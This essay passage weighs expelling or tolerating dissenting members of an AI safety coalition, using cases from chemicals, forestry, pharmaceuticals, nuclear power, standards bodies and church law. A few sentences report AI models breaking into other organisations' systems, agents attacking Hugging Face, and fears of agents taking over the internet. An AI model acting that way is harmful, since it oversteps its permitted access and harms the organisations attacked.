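The larger difficulty for the argument is that none of the companies faced a real threat of expulsion. King and Lenox therefore show that a code can fail when no sanctions back it, which supports the second premise, but not that sanctions would have made the code work. Their result is still evidence against relying on a power to expel that is never used, since the association had a removal policy on paper throughout.

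The association later applied more pressure without expelling anyone. From 1996 it gave a board committee the names of lagging companies, and board members and staff urged them to do more. Some of the companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 the association decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send them the list. By 2002 it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a defence of Responsible Care quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King recalls in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal government report credited his research with Lenox with helping to improve the programme.

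### Trade programmes that removed members

Comparing programmes that have expelled members with programmes that have not comes closer to testing the threat. In 2003, Lenox and Nash examined whether cleaner or dirtier companies had joined each of four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary of the results, at least one programme had attracted the more polluting companies and another had attracted cleaner ones. Lenox also reports that the programmes that avoided adverse selection, unlike the less successful ones, had a history of expelling members who did not comply.

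Nash ranks industry codes by their toughest sanction. The two ranked at expulsion are the chemical distributors' Responsible Distribution Process and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American Forest & Paper Association launched in 1994 after surveys found that about 55% of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. Responsible Care ranks lower because its toughest sanction is disclosure to other members, and the textile industry's voluntary code ranks lower still.

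The pattern fits the argument for expulsion, but it comes from only four programmes. The forestry and textile programmes differed in their products, customers and critics as well as their sanctions, and Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation. The comparison also concerns which companies joined, and a programme could attract clean companies by deterring dirty ones, which would keep polluting outside it. That would be a poor result for an AI coalition, even if its membership looked good.

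The forestry programme also shows how hard it is to count removals. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported departures while critics were attacking the programme for having no independent certification. A company that leaves during such a dispute may be escaping the rules or rejecting them as too weak, and the membership figure falls either way. Rules with penalties also let outsiders press for enforcement when members would rather not act. Ten years later, environmental groups tried to use the programme's rules against two of the largest timber companies. BuildingGreen's *Groups Challenge Timber Companies Under SFI Rules* reported that the Seattle Audubon Society accused Weyerhaeuser of harming spotted owls, and that the Natural Resources Council of Maine asked the programme to withdraw Plum Creek's certification for breaking state forestry laws.

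The record is clearer for chemical distributors. In 1992 their association suspended several companies that had missed a deadline for assessing themselves. All of them later met the association's requirements and rejoined, much as Nestlé did after the palm oil roundtable suspended it in 2018. In 1995 the association expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by a third party, and it later expelled nine more companies for refusing them. By April 2000 auditors had completed over 120 reviews and found that three companies needed a second one. Nash adds that a company with deficient systems had a year to correct them.

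All these sanctions were for refusing to report or be inspected, which is easy to prove and doesn't require judging whether a warehouse was dangerous. The association thus used expulsion to raise *p*, the chance of detecting other breaches, and gave companies time to repair what the auditors found. This approach is sensible for AI developers too, because their most serious faults may go undetected until outsiders inspect them.

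The distributors could do this partly because membership was worth having. Chemical manufacturers were under pressure from Responsible Care to check who handled their products, and many distributors wanted a single audit instead of a separate one from each supplier. But the association kept the names of the companies it removed secret, so customers couldn't easily act on an expulsion. It isn't known whether the twelve companies became safer or more careless after they left.

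### Suspensions in medicine and peer pressure in nuclear power

The British pharmaceutical industry uses a public version of the same sanction. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry has a code on how companies may promote medicines, and a separate authority investigates complaints and publishes its decisions. The association's board can suspend or expel a member for serious breaches.

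The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry suspended the Japanese company Astellas for a year in 2016, after company staff misled investigators looking into a promotional meeting with doctors. Further breaches came to light, and in 2017 the association's board extended the suspension by another year. Astellas kept selling its medicines while auditors returned to check on it, and the suspension ended in 2018.

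In March 2023 the board suspended the Danish company Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had sponsored weight-management courses for health professionals that promoted its own drug, and had not made its role clear enough. Astellas' suspension several years earlier had not deterred it. Novo Nordisk launched its obesity drug Wegovy in Britain during its own suspension, so membership was evidently worth much less to it than the market.

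But both companies were still supervised while suspended. They continued to accept the code and the authority's decisions, and a government regulator had legal power over their advertising in any case. The suspensions took away a public endorsement and a say in the association's affairs. An AI coalition could copy this by having members agree, when they join, that their safety duties and the auditors' access continue during a suspension. Such a promise would be harder to enforce without a regulator to back it.

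US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and rate every plant, and the chief executives of the operating companies hear the ratings in front of their peers. If a company doesn't improve, INPO can write to the company's board. INPO does not rely on expulsion, which would make little sense for a body that wants to inspect every reactor.

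The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the hardest test of this method. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan, concluded that senior management was at fault, and told the board so in early 1988. The chairman and president soon left, and the plant began to restart in 1989.

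Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom only after the regulator had closed the plant, when the directors were losing money every day and had a strong reason to listen. King and Lenox draw a similar conclusion about INPO in general. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who thought that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents but described the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

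Insurance added to the pressure, because the nuclear industry's mutual insurer expects operators to belong to INPO and considers INPO's assessments. Poor safety can therefore cost a company money well before an accident. Regulated utilities also competed less than companies in most industries because they did not usually take each other's customers, so an operator could help a struggling plant without strengthening a rival.

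AI developers lack most of these supports. They compete fiercely, no regulator can close a laboratory on a coalition's advice, and no insurer is known to require membership of one. Like nuclear operators, though, they are few and share the consequences of a disaster, which makes it more important to keep a dangerous member under inspection. A coalition could also combine the two models. It could first criticize a member privately and write to its board, then suspend it publicly while continuing to audit it, and expel it only if it refused the audits.

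### Voluntary AI commitments

Research on voluntary AI commitments has so far measured what companies do when they face no threat of sanctions. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on that commitment.

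A low score may reflect limited disclosure as well as neglect, because a company might protect its weights well but say little about how. The gaps between companies still fit the second premise, because all 16 could claim credit for the same pledge, though some gave the public far more evidence of keeping it than others. The late and missing safety frameworks after the Seoul summit follow the same pattern.

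Neither case shows whether the threat of expulsion would have helped, because nobody had reason to expect it. A study could test this by comparing how well companies meet similar duties with and without a penalty, or by following the same companies before and after a coalition introduces one. The Accord's deadlines for hiring auditors could be studied this way if its signatories ever agree on a sanction.

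### What happens after an AI developer is expelled

The fourth premise is the weakest for AI, because an expelled developer could go on building models. It might drop precautions it had taken only because the coalition asked for them, and its former partners would have less chance to notice. In the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, most expelled players soon stopped contributing to their new group's fund. In the round when the others removed them, expelled players had contributed about six dollars out of ten on average, and most had contributed something.

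Expulsion still reduces the danger overall only if it frightens enough other companies into taking precautions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coalition has ten members, each with a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. It expels one, whose chance rises to 10%, and four others adopt precautions that cut their chance to 3% each. The expelled company adds 0.05 to the expected number of incidents and the other four subtract 0.08, so the expulsion reduces the danger. If the coalition had only four members and the expulsion led just one other to adopt these precautions, the reduction would be only 0.02 and the expulsion would increase the danger.

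A coalition of frontier AI developers would be closer to the smaller coalition, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An expelled company might be among the leaders. Expelling it would look like a worse choice if its models could do more damage than those of the other members.

One argument for expulsion is that a coalition has little influence over a member that ignores its rules, so it loses little by expelling it. This is partly true at present, since neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Accord is known to let members inspect one another's work, and an expelled company would escape little scrutiny. If the planned Standards Authority tests models and investigates incidents, its members will have more to lose from expulsion, which will make the threat stronger. But carrying out the threat would also do more harm to the public, because the expelled company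 would escape that scrutiny.

A coalition may also not dare to expel a leading company. Lenox thought that Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if giants such as Dow and DuPont had left. An AI coalition also depends on a few large developers for money, expertise and credibility. They know this, so the threat may be believable only to smaller members. The students in the experiment expelled people even though it cost them money, apparently because free riders annoyed them. A board of corporate representatives may be more forgiving of an offender that pays a large part of the budget, or less forgiving of a troublesome rival.

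### Consequences attached to membership

Customers, insurers and governments could make expulsion matter more by treating members differently from other companies. In the invented example of the deterrence condition, the developer stood to lose membership worth $100 million and cheated. If it also held a $50 million contract that required membership, it would have $150 million at stake. With a 30% chance of expulsion, its expected loss would be $45 million, which exceeds the $40 million cost of the precautions, so it would comply.

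Older industries offer some support for this reply. Nash suggests that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their main suppliers to be certified to an international environmental standard, and chemical companies that wanted to keep selling to them had to pay attention to the requirement. For AI, a hospital group or a bank could ask for a current audit under the coalition's rules before buying a model, and an insurer could charge more to cover a developer that refused an audit.

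Governments have stronger tools. Lenox suggests that a state could favour members of a sound programme when it awards contracts or reviews permits, and could reduce their fines for violations. He adds that the programme must first have shown that it can keep out or remove companies that join to deflect scrutiny, a condition that would apply equally to AI. Otherwise the government would be rewarding companies merely for being members. In later work for the Tuck School of Business, King found that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

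These consequences can depend on an independent audit rather than on membership. A customer that requires an audit gets the protection it wants even if the developer has been expelled, and the developer still has a reason to stay safe. Requiring membership would give the coalition's leading companies power over a rival's sales, which they might use against a competitor whose models were no more dangerous than their own. Tying the contract to the audit makes expulsion a weaker threat, but it keeps the expelled company under outside inspection.

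## Disagreement about risk and the case for tolerating it

A coalition that can expel a company for refusing an audit could use the same vote to expel a company whose opinions it dislikes. Only a stated disagreement counts as a dissenting view, because nobody can check private doubts. Skipping a test is conduct rather than dissent, even if the company believes the test is pointless.

It is sometimes unclear whose opinions count as a company's. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and that October he told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." The Forum had required Meta to show a record of building safety measures into its development process, but there is no sign that it objected to LeCun's remarks. Meta was still a member in 2025. In August 2026 the Forum's homepage listed only Anthropic,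 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it is unclear whether Meta and Amazon had left. A coalition would do best to hold a company responsible only for its official statements and those of its chief executive, because otherwise any outspoken scientist could put an employer's membership at risk.

### Four forms of dissent

A member can disagree about the size of the risk, the remedy, or the coalition's own policy. It can also refuse to sign a statement. Many companies dissent in one of these ways and agree on the rest.

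Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was zero chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Only weeks earlier, he had advised AI laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). LeCun, who has since left Meta, doubts that today's technology will get far enough to be so dangerous. He called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI could "kill us all" and that time might be running out (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

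People who agree that the risk is serious still disagree about the remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

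Others think this is far too little. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pressed Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei has objections to a pause besides the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead, and those might still apply under a worldwide agreement.

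Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dissents in the other direction. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* reported that Huang would rely on existing law until someone shows a gap in it.

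A company can share a coalition's aims and still disagree with its policy. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In remarks quoted by CNA, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who gets to write them. Cohere is not among the companies planning the Standards Authority, but a member could make the same complaint. This form of dissent needs the most protection because it criticises the people who vote on expulsion.

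Refusing to sign a statement is the hardest act to interpret, because a company might reject the statement's estimate of the risk, object to one legal duty in it, or dislike being asked to sign a rival's draft. The coalition should ask for the reason before drawing any conclusion.

The two sides also accuse each other of bad faith. Huang has said that AI leaders who warn of doom must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Hinton has suggested that Nvidia profits from rapid development (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Both could be right about their opponents' motives and still be wrong about the risk. Every AI developer has money at stake in how the public sees the danger, so a coalition that expelled members for self-interested opinions would have to expel them all.

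### What a belief requirement screens out

The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to acknowledge the risks of frontier models in public, which is the nearest thing to a belief requirement in an AI coalition. It is uncertain how much this rule matters, because the short version of the criteria in the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) includes a track record of safety, shown partly through "documentation", but does not mention acknowledgement.

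Of four hypothetical companies, two test their models thoroughly and two do not. In each pair, one company admits that frontier models are dangerous and the other denies it. A rule requiring thorough testing would exclude the two that do not test thoroughly. Also requiring companies to acknowledge the danger would exclude one more, the company that tests thoroughly but denies the danger.

Few real developers fit that description. Huang denies that AI will end the world, but he says the industry must develop it safely. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*, he told Fortune that he would accept no cybersecurity incidents. He could probably satisfy the Forum's wording without changing his mind. A stricter rule requiring members to say that AI might cause human extinction would exclude him.

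The best defence of a belief requirement is that no set of rules covers everything. A company that takes a danger seriously may look for problems that the written tests miss, while one that thinks the danger imaginary will probably do the minimum. This is plausible, but the events of 2026 suggest that public statements are a weak guide to conduct. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about AI for years, and their companies' models still broke into other organisations' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that society may have to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, a more relaxed view of ordinary incidents than Huang's. The comparison covers only a few companies, and those with the most capable models have more opportunities for serious accidents. Even so, it shows that worry about extinction does not always go with careful testing.

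A company can also claim a belief it does not hold. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. An acknowledgement is much easier to fake than a risk report, so the rule would keep a company that lied about its views and exclude one that had done the same tests but admitted it disagreed.

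A second defence is that a company that has acknowledged a danger cannot later claim not to have known about it. The coalition could get this benefit by requiring each member to publish its own estimate of the main risks, with the tests and reasoning behind it. A member that thought the chance of disaster was close to zero would have to explain why, and others could check whether its evidence supported the claim.

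The same kind of rule could be used to expel members who worry about AI risk. Huang told Fortune that people who expect AI to end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". A coalition of optimistic companies that adopted that principle would remove the members most likely to notice a catastrophic danger.

### How widely experts disagree

The argument for tolerating dissent is that if experts disagree widely about AI risk, a coalition cannot treat its own estimate as settled, and its majority may be wrong. Dissenters may know or notice something that would correct the mistake. Punishing them could silence other members with similar doubts.

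The first of these claims has the most evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among specialists on AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters.

More discussion did not close the gap. In 2023 the institute asked 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to debate and research the question for eight weeks. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the researchers asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was about 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

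The people who build AI also disagree among themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in most versions of the question.

Those estimates predate the systems of 2026, but newer forecasts of AI progress also differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's standard is demanding, since AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build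 its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These forecasts concern different events, which sometimes makes people seem further apart than they are. Huang put the probability of the world ending by 2030 at zero, and many people who worry about extinction later in the century would also consider that unlikely. Hinton's estimate of 10% or more is for a longer and vaguer period, and Geo News notes that it is his judgement of an uncertain future, not the result of a scientific test. A coalition should at least ask members to name the outcome and the date before deciding that they disagree.

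Some of these opinions are better than others, because some forecasters have better records and some arguments contain mistakes. But a belief requirement that excluded a company for putting the risk as low as the superforecasters' median, or for putting it above 10%, would exclude a view that careful people hold after months of study.

### Why a majority may be wrong

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument against silencing a minority. The suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes they cannot be mistaken. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it will forget the reasons for their own view and hold it as a prejudice.

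A simple calculation shows how much trust a vote deserves. Suppose that five companies each have a 70% chance of judging a risk correctly, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The majority does better than any single member but is still wrong about one time in six. If all five rely on the same research and make the same mistakes, the chance that the majority is right falls back to 70%. AI developers use the same published research, hire each other's staff, and sometimes share contractors. Anthropic, Meta and Google all relied on Irregular's faulty test environments, so their agreement that a test was safe would have been little better evidence than one company's opinion.

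A majority of informed people can be wrong about AI in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That mistake concerns capabilities, so it does not prove that the more alarmed estimates of risk are right.

A coalition cannot wait for certainty before it acts, and Mill did not think anyone had to. He thought people could act on their best judgement as long as others remained free to challenge it, since surviving such challenges was what justified their confidence. In a coalition, this means that the majority can require every member to test for biological risks, including one that thinks the tests are a waste of money, but that member may keep arguing that the rule should change.

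### What dissenters contribute

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that dissent improves other people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. In an experiment she published with Julianne Kwan in 1987, participants in groups of four looked at strings of letters containing a word in capitals, such as NOW, and named the first word they noticed. Most people read forwards. The researchers told some participants that the other three in their group had repeatedly seen the word spelled backwards, WON, and told others that only one person had.

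Everyone then tried to form as many words as possible from new strings. People who thought the majority had read backwards copied them and read forwards less, so they gained nothing overall. People who thought only one person had done so read forwards, backwards and in mixed orders, and found more words. The unusual answer had prompted them to look for other possibilities instead of copying it.

Pretending to disagree does not seem to work as well as actually disagreeing. In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with people they had assigned to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led others to produce more original thoughts about the problem. A coalition that removed its sceptics and then asked a loyal member to argue their case might lose much of the benefit of dissent.

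A larger experiment, by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), tested whether groups reached better decisions by asking 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates. Each person had only part of the information, and members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they had. Groups whose members had all favoured the same wrong candidate beforehand almost never found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences found it more often, even when nobody had preferred the right candidate at first, mainly because they discussed the evidence more intensively. They did better still if one member had favoured the right candidate from the start.

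An AI coalition resembles this task in that each developer sees its own test results and incidents but only some of its rivals'. But the participants had no commercial reason to withhold information, and they spent a short time on a problem with a correct answer. Disagreement among people who work together for years can also turn into hostility. De Dreu and Weingart's 2003 review found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse, though a larger review in 2012 found little relationship on average. The experiments support keeping dissenters in the discussion, particularly on technical questions, but they do not show that more disagreement is always better.

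### How sanctions silence other members

Groups tend to reject people who disagree with them, even when no rule requires it. Stanley Schachter tested this in *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951), using 32 newly formed clubs of male university students. Each club discussed how to treat a young offender called Johnny Rocco, on a scale from love to punishment. Most members favoured leniency. Schachter placed three paid actors in each club. The "deviate" argued for severe punishment throughout, the "slider" started with that position but gradually adopted the group's view, and the "mode" agreed with the group throughout.

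Club members at first spent much of the discussion trying to persuade the "deviate", who held out against the group's view. Afterwards, when they ranked whom they would keep if the club had to shrink or split, they put him last. They also tended to give him the dullest committee work. They accepted the "slider", who came round to the group's view, about as readily as the "mode", who had shared it throughout. Rejection was stronger in clubs where the topic was relevant to the club's purpose, as risk is to a safety coalition.

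When Robert Emerson repeated the experiment with high-school students in 1954, he found less rejection than Schachter had. Eric Wesselmann and colleagues (2014) also found that groups tended to reject the deviate, but less strongly than in Schachter's study, and they did not clearly reproduce his findings about group cohesion and communication. Groups probably do tend to reject dissenters, though how strongly depends on the setting. A company's board may also be less sensitive to disapproval than a student who has just joined a club.

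Schachter measured how groups treated the dissenter, but the claim about silencing concerns the other members. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s come closer to testing that claim. Asch asked people to match lines by length after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the error about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they went along with the error only a quarter as often.

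In one variation, this ally left partway through, saying he had an appointment. Participants then made more mistakes, though some of his influence lasted. Their mistakes rose much more sharply in another variation, where the ally stayed but began agreeing with the majority. If coalitions work similarly, expelling a dissenter would make other doubters less willing to speak, and pressing the dissenter to recant might be worse. But Asch's ally left for a harmless reason, so the experiment did not test the added fear that an expulsion might cause.

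In the public goods experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, a few votes for expulsion were usually enough to make a player contribute more. A company that received a few votes because of its opinions might similarly change what it said. The threat of expulsion, which is useful against careless testing, would then also hide disagreement, and the coalition would have no record of the views its members had stopped expressing.

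### Shared purpose and delaying tactics

Critics of tolerance can reply that any association needs a shared purpose. A group that campaigns to halt AI development, for example, could hardly keep a member that argued for accelerating it. Mill himself wrote that people have a right to avoid company they dislike, so a private coalition that chooses its members is exercising its own freedom.

This objection is sound for a body whose main work is to express an opinion. If five companies campaign together for a law, a company that opposes the law has no reason to belong. A standards body can define its purpose more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, for example, names particular threats. Companies can exchange reports of hacking attempts while disagreeing about whether AI will ever escape human control. The Standards Authority's planned work would not require agreement on that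 either.

This reply has a limit. A member that thought biological misuse was impossible would have little reason to contribute to work on biological threats, and might try to end that work. The coalition could let the member state its objection openly and ask whether it still accepted the duty to contribute, much as American Presbyterian ministers have been able to declare "scruples" about parts of their church's creed. The coalition could then hold the member to the duty if it accepted, or treat a refusal as a dispute about conduct.

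A more practical worry is that a member may express doubt to delay or prevent action. Oil companies, car makers and other industrial firms formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent years stressing the uncertainty of climate science and opposing limits on emissions. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established. They also found the main contrarian theories unconvincing, but the coalition left that assessment out of the version it circulated. The New York Times reported this in 2009, after the draft had emerged in a lawsuit.

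The Global Climate Coalition was a group whose leading members shared its line, not a dissenter within a larger body. Companies that changed their minds left, including BP, Shell and Ford by the end of 1999, and the organisation closed in 2002. Its history is a warning both that an industry can use doubt to delay action and that a coalition that expects loyalty to its message can drive out the members who would have corrected it.

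The clearest fault in the climate case was that the coalition told the public that questions were open when its own advisers had told it that some of them were largely settled. An AI coalition could forbid members to misstate their own test results, whether to hide a danger or to exaggerate one. It could enforce that rule without deciding how large the risk is, because the rule concerns evidence the company holds. Honest dissent can also cause delay, so a coalition needs a way to make decisions without everyone's agreement.

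### Deciding without unanimity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". Pete Resnick explained the idea in a 2014 memo, RFC 7282. The chair of a working group looks for unresolved technical problems rather than simply counting supporters. If one participant identifies a serious flaw that nobody can answer, there is no rough consensus, even with a hundred people in favour. The group has to address every objection, but if it has properly considered one and concluded that it does not justify a change, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees.

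This rule removes much of the power to delay, because a participant who repeats an answered objection cannot block a decision. The others therefore have less reason to remove that participant. The rule also protects a lone participant with a good argument better than a vote would. But it requires a lot of trust in the chair, who must judge whether the group has really answered the objection. In an AI coalition, the chair would need to be independent of the competing companies.

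The IETF dealt with disruptive people separately. RFC 3683, which Marshall Rose wrote in 2004, described how its leadership could revoke someone's right to post on its mailing lists. The procedure was aimed at people whose repeated off-topic or inflammatory messages kept others from working. The memo called good-faith disagreement "a healthy part of the consensus-driven process". The leadership had to identify the messages at issue and invite community comments before it decided. Someone who lost the right to post could ask for it back after a year.

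The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, lets participants file a "formal objection" to a decision. Objectors give their reasons and are expected to propose a change that would satisfy them. Since 2023, a council drawn from W3C's elected bodies and management has ruled on objections that staff cannot resolve. If the council overrules an objection, the work can proceed, and the objection stays on the record.

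A dispute over copy-protected video tested the older version of this system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and W3C member, objected to a standard that would let browsers play such video. It wanted companies to promise not to sue security researchers who found flaws in the protection. The consortium's director overruled the objections, and the foundation and its allies forced a vote of the members in 2017, in which 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The consortium published its standard without expelling anyone, but it lost a member that represented people outside the industry when the foundation resigned.

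Both bodies write standards that companies are mostly free to ignore. An AI safety rule would do little good if every company that disagreed could ignore it. An AI coalition could use rough consensus to adopt its rules and formal objections to record disagreement, but the rules would still need to bind the objectors.

### Refusing all or part of the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how an institution can allow refusal while keeping its requirements. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

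Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong path on AI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, TechInformed reports, criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Both companies must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's obligations on transparency and copyright.

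Kroet counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The European Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 full signatories, plus a separate note that xAI signed only one chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 21, but Meta and Nvidia are not. At least one company, Accexible, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September. The list doesn't include reasons for changes, so the public cannot tell whether a missing company withdrew, ceased to qualify or was removed. A coalition would have to publish the reason for a departure if it wanted outsiders to be able to tell a resignation from an expulsion.

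Companies that refuse to sign the code are at a disadvantage. Signatories get more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. *AI Act*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, notes that the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that don't sign. Some extra checking is reasonable, since a regulator needs more time to assess a method it has not already approved. But if a company had proved that its own method worked as well and still faced a larger fine for the same breach, the larger fine would start to look like a penalty for its opinion of the code.

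Refusing one text is also weak evidence of a company's attitude to others. In July 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, though Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that the company still warned against unnecessary regulatory complexity. Meta signed the White House Accord two months later.

The EU can let companies refuse to sign the code because the AI Act binds them either way. A voluntary coalition has no such law, but its members could agree to a short list of duties when they join. Each company could meet those duties by the coalition's standard method or by another that an independent auditor finds equally effective. A member could then reject the standard method, explain publicly why it thinks the method is misguided, and remain in good standing as long as its own method passes the audit.

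## Churches that expelled for doctrine and for scandal

A coalition that lets members reject its methods but not its duties must decide which disagreements it can accept. Churches have made such decisions for most of their history. They have also removed people for bad behaviour, and many had separate rules for doctrine and conduct. Their records show that an organisation can judge the two separately but can also easily confuse them.

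### Heresy, schism and scandal

The Catholic Church has some of the most detailed rules on both grounds. The definitions of heresy and schism below come from the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, and the definition of scandal from the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*:

- Heresy is a baptised person's obstinate denial or doubt of a truth that the Church teaches as revealed by God.
- Schism is a refusal to submit to the pope, or to remain in communion with the Catholics who do. A schismatic may accept every doctrine.
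- Scandal is an attitude or behaviour that leads someone else to do evil.

The requirement that heresy be "obstinate" excludes people who are simply mistaken, since persistence is what separates heresy from innocent error, according to *Heresy (Canon Law)*. A private doubt isn't punishable either, because the Vatican's penal rules cover only external acts, and a statement of doctrine isn't an offence if nobody perceives it.

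Scandal in the church's sense is conduct that leads others to do wrong, which is different from public embarrassment. The Catholic Health Association's *Just Because It Shocks Doesn't Make It Scandal* quotes the theologian Bernard Häring, who considered shock and anger superficial by comparison. An AI developer that skipped a promised test would cause this kind of scandal if its rivals then dropped the same test to keep up.

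The penalties differ too. Under the Vatican's current rules, a heretic or schismatic is excommunicated automatically, without a verdict. An excommunicated person may not receive the sacraments (rites such as baptism and communion) or hold church office. A priest who lives with a partner faces suspension first. If he persists after a warning, his superiors can add further penalties, up to dismissal from the clergy.

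Some acts also bring automatic excommunication, such as breaking the secrecy of confession, but killing an ordinary person does not. This order of severity makes sense for an institution whose first duty is to protect a faith, but a safety coalition would need roughly the reverse, with unsafe conduct punished more severely than dissent.

The rules on fault are easier for a coalition to adopt. Carelessness is punished only if a particular law covers it, but a judge must increase the penalty for an offender who foresaw the harm and did not take the precautions a careful person would have taken. Unless an excommunication is automatic, the authorities must first warn the offender and allow time for repentance. They class excommunication as "medicinal" because its purpose is to bring the person back.

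Doctrine and scandal overlap as grounds for expulsion. According to the Catechism, opinion can cause scandal. The Church can also impose extra penalties on a heretic whose views cause grave scandal. A coalition that made "leading others into carelessness" a ground for expulsion could therefore use it against a chief executive who called the danger overblown, unless it limited the ground to acts.

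### The Donatist dispute

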